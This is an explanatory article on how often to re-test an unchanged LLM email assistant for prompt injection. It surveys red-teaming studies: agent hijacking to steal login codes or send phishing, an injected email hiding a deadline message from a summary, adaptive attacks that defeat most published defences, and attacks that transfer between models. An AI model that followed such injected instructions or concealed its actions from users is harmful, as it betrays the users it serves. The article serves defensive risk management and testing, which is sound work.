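# How Often to Re-test an Unchanged LLM System for Prompt Injection

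## What re-testing an unchanged system is for

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. A company that deploys such software can test it for this weakness before launch and after each change. What to do about an unchanged system is less obvious. Researchers keep publishing new ways to attack language models, so last year's test may misstate this year's risk even though the software is identical. Re-testing costs money, but so does each month that the owner is unaware of an attack that works.

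In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because of how they handle text. The model receives the developer's instructions and the material it has to process as one run of text, and it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Nothing inside the model separates the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. Databases once had a similar problem, but programmers can mark input as data so that the engine never executes it. David C thinks language models may never have an equivalent fix, and he tells owners to manage prompt injection as a risk that remains after every defence is in place.

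### An email assistant and the people who would attack it

Staff at a hypothetical company use an email and calendar assistant. The assistant reads each user's incoming mail, including attachments, and their calendar, including invitations from outside the company. It can search the mailbox, draft, send and forward messages, and create or move meetings. It runs on a pinned model, a version fixed by a dated name or by stored weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the provider should not replace it. When the company deployed the assistant, it ran a full test, called the baseline test, to compare with later results.

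Anyone who knows a user's email address can send text to this assistant. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* is a good guide to what an attacker would want. It describes experiments in which staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried to make an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) send a two-factor login code to a stranger, or look up everyone the user was meeting that day and send each of them a personalised phishing email. Both goals suit the email assistant, since login codes often arrive by email and the calendar lists the user's meetings. For the worst case, David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the tools, which here means reading the whole mailbox and writing to colleagues in the user's name.

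Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the system. For example, someone who finds a colleague's session open could enter text that gets the assistant to disregard the developer's rule against forwarding mail outside the company. In indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, the attacker puts instructions in material the system reads, such as an email, web page or file. For example, a stranger could send the user what looks like an ordinary supplier's email, and the assistant could follow instructions hidden in it while summarising the morning's mail. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes the two by what the attacker needs. Direct injection requires access to the model's input, while indirect injection requires control over an outside resource. The second requirement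 is very easy to meet for an email assistant, because a mailbox accepts text from outsiders.

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid, as when a user coaxes the assistant into drafting a threatening letter. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats jailbreaking as one possible form or goal of prompt injection, which also covers data theft and misuse of tools. An attacker who wants a copy of an invoice doesn't need the assistant to produce anything forbidden, because forwarding email is part of its normal work. A model that does very well on tests of refusing harmful requests may therefore still forward the invoice.

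Testers report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In an invented example, if 14 of 200 hostile emails lead the assistant to forward mail to an outsider, the rate is 7%. The rate depends a good deal on how many times testers try each attack. CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five hostile tasks and measured an average rate of 57% with one attempt per attack. The average rose to 80% with 25 attempts per attack, because a model can respond differently to identical input. The higher figure is the better guide for a mailbox, since a stranger can easily send 25 emails.

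Those 200 emails, stored and sent again unchanged at every test, would make up a fixed attack set. In an adaptive attack, the tester uses the responses of the particular system under test to revise the attack. If the assistant summarises a hostile email but ignores the instruction inside, the tester rewrites the email and keeps trying until something works or the time runs out. Most tests of defences use fixed sets, although real attackers adapt, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). The study therefore used an LLM-driven attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds, and ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked the model's responses before the user received them, let no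 secret through in 15,000 attacks. That result is impressive for preventing leaks in replies, but less reassuring for an assistant that can also do harm by sending a message or moving a meeting, since a filter on replies alone would not check those actions.

### What ages in a test result

Suppose the company ran its baseline test in January, and in September a researcher publishes a new class of attack that works on the pinned model. The attack would have worked in January too if anyone had thought of it. The assistant is no weaker than it was then, but people now know about more attacks.

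The January result therefore remains an accurate record that the assistant resisted 186 of these 200 invented emails on that date. But over time it becomes a worse estimate of how the assistant would fare against current attacks, because the testers could not try attacks that nobody had yet devised. New attacks can succeed far more often than existing ones. CAISI's success rate against a single model went from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with the strongest one that its red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) wrote for that model.

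In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) analysed a decade of vulnerabilities in conventional software, both open and closed-source. They found that the rate of discovery had much more to do with properties extrinsic to the software than with intrinsic ones such as quality. They called the period between a product's release and the discovery of its first vulnerability the "honeymoon". A 2014 blog post about the paper, with the same title, adds that the factors affecting how fast people find vulnerabilities are quite different from those for ordinary bugs. These findings apply to language models only by analogy, but they suggest caution about a quiet first year, which may mean that the assistant is strong or only that few capable people have looked at it.

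EU law makes this distinction in its scheme for certifying the security of IT products (the EUCC). When a certified product changes, a certificate holder who wants to keep the certificate must submit an analysis of how the changes affect the product's security. Separate rules cover the "re-assessment" of an unchanged product when the threat environment has changed. The evaluators reuse earlier results that still apply and concentrate on the parts that new threats could affect, in particular the vulnerability analysis. The holder can also request a new vulnerability assessment to reconfirm that the product resists current attacks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amends the scheme, sets out what follows a re-assessment. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If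 it fails, the certification body should withdraw the certificate, even though the product hasn't changed. The scheme was designed for IT products in general, including smart cards, rather than for language models, but the same reasoning applies to them.

A result can go stale because of new attacks, but also because the system becomes more exposed or comes to guard more valuable things. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact, and only part of that is a property of the software. If the invented company's finance department starts using the assistant, payment approvals begin to pass through mailboxes that it reads. The January success rate may still be accurate, but the company has more to lose from each successful attack. The estimate of the loss needs revising first. A new test may follow if attackers now have goals that the old one did not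 cover, because success rates vary widely between goals. Some of CAISI's five tasks had rates well above the 57% average, and others had rates far below it.

The system may also have changed without notice, for example because the provider swapped the model behind a name or an administrator edited the assistant's standing instructions. The January result then describes a system that no longer exists. Re-running the fixed attack set can help detect such a change, since a shift in its success rate beyond what chance would produce is a sign that something changed. The same set is almost useless for assessing newly known attacks, because sending the old emails to an unchanged assistant will produce the old success rate, give or take some random variation. A company that replays its stored attacks every quarter and sees a steady 7% (invented) has learned that the assistant is probably the same,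 but nothing about the attack from September.

The UK's AI Security Institute also separates system changes from outside developments. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an evaluation as a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Among its reasons to test again, it separately lists significant changes to the system after deployment and outside developments such as the discovery of new ways around safeguards.

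### The case for testing only after changes

A security team with little money might reasonably test only when something changes, not on a schedule. NHIMG, an industry group that publishes guidance for security teams, advises that "testing cadence should follow change cadence." Its triggers for a test are updates to the model, its instructions, its tools, the documents it retrieves or the policies around it, and major shifts in use. NHIMG does not say these should be the only triggers, and it acknowledges that there is no universal standard for how often to test.

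Regressions, meaning faults in something that used to work, come overwhelmingly from changes, so a test is most likely to find one straight after a change. Some of these changes look harmless. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that well-meant fine-tuning (extra training for a particular field) can erode a model's safety behaviour, because the training rewards completing the task but not staying safe. The European Commission warns that a bug fix confined to one part of a product can have unpredictable effects on the product's security.

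Good tests are also expensive. AISI estimates a few days for light automated tests and several weeks for the most thorough kind, with full expert red teaming. The same money could pay for limits on what the assistant can do, and David C puts such limits ahead of attempts to keep hostile text out. He endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then forward the user's mail. Unlike a test, a limit like that works against attacks that nobody has published yet.

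If the system changes often, testing after changes brings much of the benefit of scheduled testing without extra tests. A team that changes its assistant every month and includes current attacks in each test will never have test results more than about a month out of date.

This last argument also shows where the policy fails. Systems get tested only as often as they change, so a pinned assistant that nobody touches for two years gets no tests in that time. At the invented rate of two new working attacks a year, four would be in circulation by the end, and the company would know of none of them through its own testing. The policy also creates a perverse incentive, because a company that pins its model for stability exempts itself from re-testing. NHIMG's list of triggers has the same gap, since every entry concerns the system or its use and none covers newly published attacks. Adding that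 trigger would help, but only if somebody at the company heard of the attack and recognised that it applied.

Limiting what the assistant can do reduces the risk from prompt injection but does not eliminate it. An assistant that could not act on outsiders' emails could not accept a customer's meeting request, so the company will allow it some powers to keep it useful. The company then needs to know how easily current attacks can misuse those powers.

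### What the company has to decide

Re-testing an unchanged system can uncover relevant attacks earlier, meaning newly known attacks that would work on this system and that a real attacker could use. Regressions do come from changes, and budgets are limited, but it is a mistake to conclude that spending $8,000 to test an unchanged system gains nothing. In the invented example, a full re-test costs $8,000, two relevant attacks become known each year, and each costs the company $10,000 for every month that the company doesn't discover it. An attack that becomes known in February and goes unnoticed until the following January has cost $110,000 by then. Monthly testing would keep such delays short, but the tests alone would cost $96,000 a year. Both calculations optimistically assume that a test finds the attack and that the company then blocks it.

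The company has to choose how much to spend on tests each year and how to space them. It settles both by choosing a re-test interval, the time between two scheduled full tests. A short formula can balance the price of testing against the cost of discovering an attack late. The cost of late discovery affects the interval at least as much as the price of a test does. If the assistant could only sort newsletters, and an undiscovered attack cost the company $100 a month (again an invented figure), the attack would take 80 months to cost as much as one re-test.

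## Checking that the system really has not changed

A re-test interval applies to a system that stays the same between tests. The company therefore needs a record of exactly what it tested and a way to notice when the running system differs from it.

### What has to stay fixed

Pinning the model keeps only one part of the email assistant constant. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, lists models, search indexes, tools and policies as things that change repeatedly. The company can call the assistant unchanged only if seven parts match the record.

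| Part | How it can change unnoticed | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The company uses a general name that the provider points at newer releases, or the provider swaps the model behind a dated name | The full dated name, and the name that comes back with each response; for stored weights, a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | An administrator edits a line, or software fills in the date | The complete text the model receives, after software has filled in every blank |
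| Tools and permissions | A supplier updates the calendar connector, or IT staff widen mailbox access for another project | Tool descriptions and versions, and an export of the assistant's permissions |
| Retrieval sources | Someone adds a shared folder to the search index | The list of sources and the search settings |
| Filters | A supplier retrains the filter or edits its rules | Version, rules and thresholds |
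| Sampling settings | A software update alters a default that the company never set | Every value, set explicitly |
| Provider's serving software | The provider changes hardware, compresses the model or reroutes requests | Any configuration code in the responses, the provider's change notices, and the results of regular checks |

The company can check most of these with a nightly script that compares the live configuration with the saved one. Retrieval takes some judgement, because new mail arrives all day. The company can reasonably call the system unchanged as long as the assistant reads the same sources through the same search settings. Tests should use a frozen copy of a mailbox so that new mail doesn't affect the results.

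Sampling settings control how the model picks each token. At a temperature of zero it picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it sometimes picks less likely ones. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), a small study of indirect prompt injection, is a good example of what to record. It lists the temperature, the limit on response length, the random seed and how much reasoning the model did before answering. Attacks succeeded in 7 of 24 attempts without visible reasoning and 4 of 23 with it. Those numbers are too small to establish a difference, but the possibility of one is a reason to record the reasoning setting.

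### The date in the system prompt

Many models come with a chat template, code that formats each request before the model reads it. Some templates write the current date into the system prompt, so the prompt changes every day even if nobody edits it. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured the effect of the date on 786 jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, when the system prompt carried the date 26 April 2026. When re-run with that date and an identical set-up, all 786 succeeded again, and the responses matched character for character.

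The researchers then changed only the date. On nine other dates between 2024 and 2026, 68% to 85% of the prompts whose success they had reproduced still worked. More than half of these prompts failed on at least one of the eight dates that the researchers had picked at random, but only 2.5% failed on all eight.

The researchers kept only prompts that had worked on 26 April, so changing the date could turn successes into failures but not the reverse. They did not re-run prompts that had failed that day, some of which might have succeeded on another date. The result therefore does not mean that the model is a third safer on some days. On ordinary benchmark questions, Zahran and colleagues counted changes in both directions across six models. Switching between two plausible dates changed a median 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while the overall score typically moved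 by only about two percentage points. An overall attack success rate may be similarly stable even if individual attacks work on some dates and fail on others, although the study did not measure this. It also tested jailbreaks on small open models, not indirect prompt injection on an assistant with tools.

If a stored attack email worked against the email assistant in January and fails in June, the date alone could explain the difference, and the same email might work again in July. Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date in tests and logging it with every result. None of the eleven widely used evaluation tools they examined fixes it by default. A calendar assistant needs the real date in use, so the company can fix the date only in its tests. One fixed date suits a check for changes, but a full re-test should use several, in case the system happens to resist attacks unusually well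 on one of them.

### A point release can undo an improvement

The name of the model matters more than it may seem. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested the Anthropic models Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, a point release (minor update). It used two attack methods on each of 7,826 harmful requests, making 15,652 attempts against each model. In one method, an attacker model tried many rewordings of the request and developed the most promising. In the other, it reworded the request once, using a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

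Attacks succeeded in 5.76% of attempts against Opus 4.8 (902 successes), 2.72% against Fable 5 (426) and 8.19% against Fable 5.1 (1,282). The success rate roughly halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then roughly tripled with a point release. But on child safety, the rate under the search method fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1.

The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 has a serious problem because Franco tested Fable 5.1 months later with a newer attacker model, which may account for some of the rise. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised both methods' rates about equally, whereas persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63% and search only from 5.02% to 8.75%. This argument has some force, but one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, so a better writer might gain most there. The paper also mistakenly says that the gap under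 search disappears among attempts that the models answered, when its own results are 9.74% and 12.07%. Franco defends the direction of the change but not its size. Re-running Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the matter, but Franco has not done this.

Despite that doubt, a company should not assume that a newer version is at least as resistant as the old one. If the company's configuration uses a general model name, and the provider reassigns that name to a point release, the baseline test no longer applies.

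### Changes on the provider's side

A provider that gives a model a dated name is promising not to change it, but the customer can't inspect the provider's machines to check. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes providers updating weights, safety policies and serving software while the endpoint (the address to which customers send requests) stays the same. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after such an update, the model named in a company's compliance documents may not be the one that answers its users.

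Some of these changes are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that one bug sent requests to the wrong servers and that the company took too long to notice the problems. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

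Serving software can change attack results even if the weights stay the same. In a pilot for the date study, Zahran and colleagues upgraded one software library and got different responses to 10 of 32 stored jailbreaks, two of which switched between success and failure. Processing four prompts at a time instead of one changed 28 of the 32 responses and turned nine successes into failures.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how often endpoints change. The researchers queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, while those of Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, showed about two a year each. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, so renting such a model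 from a host does not pin it the way keeping one's own copy does. No provider confirmed any of the changes, and the method could not distinguish a new model from new hardware.

### Detecting a silent change

The company can look for silent changes by sending the assistant the same inputs on a schedule and comparing its behaviour with a reference round from the time of the baseline test. The inputs should include the fixed attack set and some harmless requests, such as summarising a particular email, because a change may affect ordinary behaviour first. *RADE* warns that comparing outcome types misses changes in the content of an answer, so some of the harmless requests should have one exact right answer.

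Two rounds will differ a little even if nothing has changed. A two-sample test estimates how often an unchanged system would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Chauvin and colleagues used one version, the permutation test, in 2025. The tester pools the outputs from both rounds, splits them at random into two groups, measures the difference between the groups, and repeats this many times. If the random groups almost never differ as much as the real rounds, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

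In the running example, suppose the company sends its 200 stored emails every week and sorts the results into three outcomes. The figures in this table are invented.

| Outcome | January reference | An ordinary week | A week after a silent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the attacker's instruction | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Ignored the instruction | 150 | 143 | 112 |
| Warned the user | 36 | 39 | 73 |
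| Test statistic | | 0.8 | 18.1 |
| Chance of such a difference with no change | | 67% | 0.01% |

The statistic here is chi-squared, which is quicker to calculate by hand than a permutation test. The last column shows 36 warnings in January and 73 in the later week, a total of 109, so an unchanged assistant would be expected to give about 54.5 in each round. Each count differs from that by 18.5, which contributes 18.5²/54.5 = 6.3 per round, or 12.6 for the two. Adding the same calculation for the other two outcomes brings the total to 18.1. With three outcomes and two rounds, the chance that an unchanged assistant would give a total of at least x is roughly e^(−x/2), which here is about 1 in 8,500.

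The attack success rate rose only from 7% to 7.5%, but the assistant warned users twice as often. A company that tracked only the success rate would have missed this change.

The alarm level depends on how many false alarms the company will tolerate. If it runs one test on the stored emails and another on the harmless requests each week, it makes 104 comparisons a year. The conventional 5% level would produce about five false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore them. A 0.1% level, or a statistic of 13.8, would produce about one in ten years. The formula assumes that ordinary variation comes only from independent random draws, but a busy server may shift many responses on the same day. The company should therefore repeat the check on several days just after the baseline test and raise the threshold if the results vary more than the formula predicts. Chauvin and colleagues used a stricter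 threshold in their 2025 monitoring, requiring a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average.

A strict alarm misses small changes. If warnings rose only from 36 to 52 and the assistant ignored correspondingly fewer instructions, the statistic would be 3.8, far below the threshold. Testers can combine evidence from several weeks, but repeating an ordinary test as data accumulate produces extra false alarms. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a sequential test, which accounts for this repetition. Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to find. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes this difficulty with providers that substitute another model part of the time.

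*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sensitive way to detect changes in the model itself. It uses very short prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, so one token appears every time. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the host had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost only about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

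A test on full text responses did less well in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), where it usually failed to detect that a provider had compressed a small model. The paper also reports large differences between copies of the same model on different serving software, so the reference round should come from the endpoint that the company uses.

An alarm means something changed, but the change may be harmless. The company should first compare its saved configuration with the live one, then send the harmless requests directly to the model. If the model's answers match the reference, the cause is probably the company's own prompt, tools or filters. If nobody can explain the alarm, the company can run a full test.

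A lack of alerts from a detector is not evidence that the system is safe against current attackers. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), stored attacks on seven AI agents succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When an attacker could revise the attacks over as many as 64 attempts, the rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

### When the provider retires the pinned model

Pinning lasts only as long as the provider keeps the model running. Anthropic says the cost of keeping old models available grows roughly in proportion to their number, so providers retire them. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. It retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, as Make warned users of its automation service in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*. Hosting platforms may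 give less notice. DigitalOcean gives 14 days, though it may adjust this for commercial models to fit the developer's schedule.

When the model is retired, the company can't apply the January result to its replacement, even one from the same family. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes managing AI agents with a framework that would suspend an agent when its model version changes, discard the reference data used to monitor it, and reinstate it only after it passes a new validation. The email assistant likewise needs a new full test and a new reference round for the change detector. The company can reuse the stored emails, but comparing the new model's responses with the old model's would only confirm that the model is different.

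The company should ideally run this test before the switch, while the old model still works. AISI estimates that the most thorough tests take several weeks, so 60 days is enough if the company starts promptly, but 14 days would allow only a light test. A company that runs its own copy of the weights avoids forced retirement, but it has to maintain the serving software itself, and a routine library upgrade becomes one more change to check.

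## How quickly an earlier test result stops describing the threat

Suppose the company's checks find no change in the email assistant between January and September. The company still needs to know how far the January attack success rate is from the rate a current attacker would achieve. Researchers have repeatedly succeeded in attacking unchanged systems that had looked safe. They did this by writing attacks for a particular system or making many more attempts, without waiting months for new attacks to appear. Their results are therefore much better evidence of how badly a first test can mislead than of how quickly a good test goes out of date.

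### Attacks written for one system

In hijacking experiments published in January 2025, CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that tests agents for indirect prompt injection in simulated office, travel, Slack and banking settings. The model it tested, from October 2024, resisted attacks already in circulation much better than its predecessor.

The strongest attack's success rate rose from 11% to 81% after CAISI and AISI wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on randomly selected office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker would not need to know much about the email assistant's surroundings.

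The 81% figure describes a two-year-old model, but later researchers have found similar gaps elsewhere. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers picked the type of adaptive attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks were automated, including an evolutionary search and a language model that learned to write attacks from its own successes. Others came from people in an online contest.

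| Defence | Method | Success rate of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Add a protective prompt tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Train the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Train the model on examples of prompt injection | 100% |
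| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screen text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Check whether incoming text disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Run the model again without the user's request and compare its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

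The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but comparing them with earlier results is more informative. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of AgentDojo's stored attacks succeeded against it. When Nasr and colleagues ran stored attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1% succeeded.

Some of these attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing the assistant would lack. The search against the detectors, for example, could see each detector's confidence score after every attempt. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail rather than how much computing power an attack needed. But the contest suggests that attackers can succeed without these advantages. Its more than 500 participants often had little information about the system they were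 attacking. On a selection of scenarios used to compare them with the search, the participants collectively succeeded in all of the scenarios and the search in 69%.

### More attempts against the same system

An attacker can also try the same attack more often. In CAISI's test, trying each attack 25 times raised the success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of all 25 failing would have been less than one in a billion. About a fifth of the attacks still failed every time, so the model must have resisted some attacks far more reliably than others. Repeating an attack helps when the model resists it only some of the time, but an attacker needs a different attack when the model resists it reliably.

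Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, collected far more attempts in a public competition in late 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. An attack generally counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. In one of the 41 scenarios, which could have happened at the invented company, a user asks for any urgent emails, and text in a marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

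The participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may well resist better than the one CAISI tested, but comparing these rates with CAISI's 81% exaggerates the improvement. CAISI's figure covers only the strongest attack, while Gray Swan's rates include all participants' failed attempts. Gray Swan's participants had the advantage of reading the agent's conversation and knowing exactly which action to aim for, but a successful attack usually scored nothing if it left a trace in the reply.

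*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of a plateau. The result of a baseline test therefore depends heavily on its size. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, a test of 200 emails finds nothing 37% of the time (0.995²⁰⁰), whereas a test of 2,000 emails finds ten successes on average. A company that ran the small test in January and the large one in September might think its assistant had become more vulnerable, even though only the size of the test had changed.

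More successful attacks do not necessarily mean more weaknesses. The roughly 60 successes against Opus 4.5 occurred in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about 30, although uneven effort by the participants may explain some of the difference. One participant contributed 63 successful attacks that were near-copies, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company counting relevant attacks should count those 63 as one.

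Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) distinguishes the share of attempts that succeed from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Reflection, an open-weight model developer, first tested its Beam model with a single fixed attack, which succeeded in 3.1% of 949 episodes on one benchmark and 3.6% of 560 on another. Gray Swan then ran an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. In several areas, including indirect prompt injection, few attempts worked, but at least one succeeded in most scenarios. Even if each attempt independently has only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 200 will succeed 87% of the time.

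*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* examined how long individual defences last. Its attacker sent ten messages per round to a chatbot with three secrets in its system prompt. Security rules in the prompt held for 49 rounds before a near-complete leak, and marking the user's input as data held for 84. The strongest defences that relied on the model were ranking the developer's instructions above the user's, which lasted 247 rounds, and putting security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt, which lasted 277.

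The attacker made almost no progress for a long time and then extracted nearly everything in a single round. After 25 rounds, the defence that eventually lasted 277 had leaked only a fragment, in one of 250 attacks, so a tester who stopped there would have had no warning of the later failure. The paper advises against relying on tests shorter than 50 to 100 rounds, but even a 100-round test would have missed the failures of the two strongest defences.

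The output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, but this is weaker evidence for the filter than it seems. The filter blocked any reply containing text copied from the system prompt, and the scoring also looked for copied text, so the scoring could hardly detect a leak that the filter had missed. A paraphrased or encoded secret could have escaped both, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would total 30,000 rather than 15,000. Most of its authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. A less publicised result is more encouraging for defences that depend on the model. A configuration with every defence except the output filter leaked fragments in 23 of 5,000 attacks but never revealed a secret.

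### Attacks that carry over from other models

Attackers may not need to spend this effort on the company's own assistant, because an attack developed on one model can work on another. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, the most susceptible.

How well attacks transferred depended heavily on which model they had originally beaten. Of the 44 sampled attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that attacks must exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions to beat a well-defended model, and that other models share this weakness. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent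 Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same asymmetry, but this is not independent confirmation because CAISI helped analyse the data.

This is a good reason to expect a pinned model to become easier to attack over time. Suppose the assistant's model was among the most robust when the company chose it. As more robust models come out, attackers turn to those, and the attacks they find may also work on the older model. The transfer tests support only part of this argument, since they compared models from roughly the same period and included only 44 attacks from the most robust one. Participants also adapted attacks that worked on one model for use on others, which may have inflated the transfer rates. The company would still have to judge whether each attack applies to its assistant.

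### Why these results do not give a half-life

It would be useful to know how long a test result takes to lose half its value. To measure this half-life, researchers would need to test one frozen system on several dates, keeping the testers' skill, budget and scoring method the same so that only the set of known attacks differed.

None of these studies did that. CAISI published the 81% result less than three months after the model it tested was released, and a capable team could probably have written similar attacks in the model's first week. If nobody had tried, the measured rate would have stayed at 11%. Gray Swan's competition lasted three weeks, and the number of attempts depended on how many people wanted the prizes. The 277 rounds in the study of defences amount to 2,770 automated messages, and how long those take depends on the attacker's budget.

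Nasr and colleagues come closest to showing an effect of time, because they attacked some defences a year or more after publication. But they say they did not need a fundamentally new kind of attack, only existing ideas carefully adapted to each defence. The developers could therefore probably have found most of these weaknesses in their own tests. They had used stored attacks, or automated attacks not designed for the defence, so their results were probably wrong from the start.

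That explanation probably does not account for everything, because attackers' tools improve as well. Nasr and colleagues used a language model to rewrite promising attacks, in a search inspired by AlphaEvolve, a system described in 2025. An old idea may become practical only once a good enough model exists to carry it out. Similarly, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a newer attacker model may explain some of the apparent weakness of Fable 5.1. Better tools make an old result less informative, even if nobody publishes a new class of attack.

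A change in scoring can also make an earlier result look out of date. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeatedly sent a model the same requests. This attack appeared to succeed 100% of the time when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The rate fell to 50% when a second model judged the content of the answers, and to about 42% in an informal manual review. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

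Such differences in scoring are common. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list seven jailbreak studies whose criteria for success range from the absence of a refusal to violation of a particular company's policy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) specifies the whole procedure so that researchers can compare later results with it. Many of the email assistant's failures are easier to score consistently because they are matters of fact. For example, software can check whether the assistant forwarded an email to an outsider, and can do so in the same way next year.

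Stored attacks can instead make a system seem safer than before. Testers save attacks because they worked, and some worked partly by luck. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Changing the date in the system prompt can have a similar effect, as Zahran and colleagues found with jailbreaks. If ten stored attacks succeeded in January and only six succeed in September (invented figures), that drop alone does not show that the assistant has improved.

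### A filter that missed more attacks over time

No published study appears to re-test one frozen language model against new attacks over several months. The closest evidence concerns a filter that looks for jailbreaks in users' messages. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dating from February to December 2023. They trained the filter on the first month's data and tested it, unchanged, on the later months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

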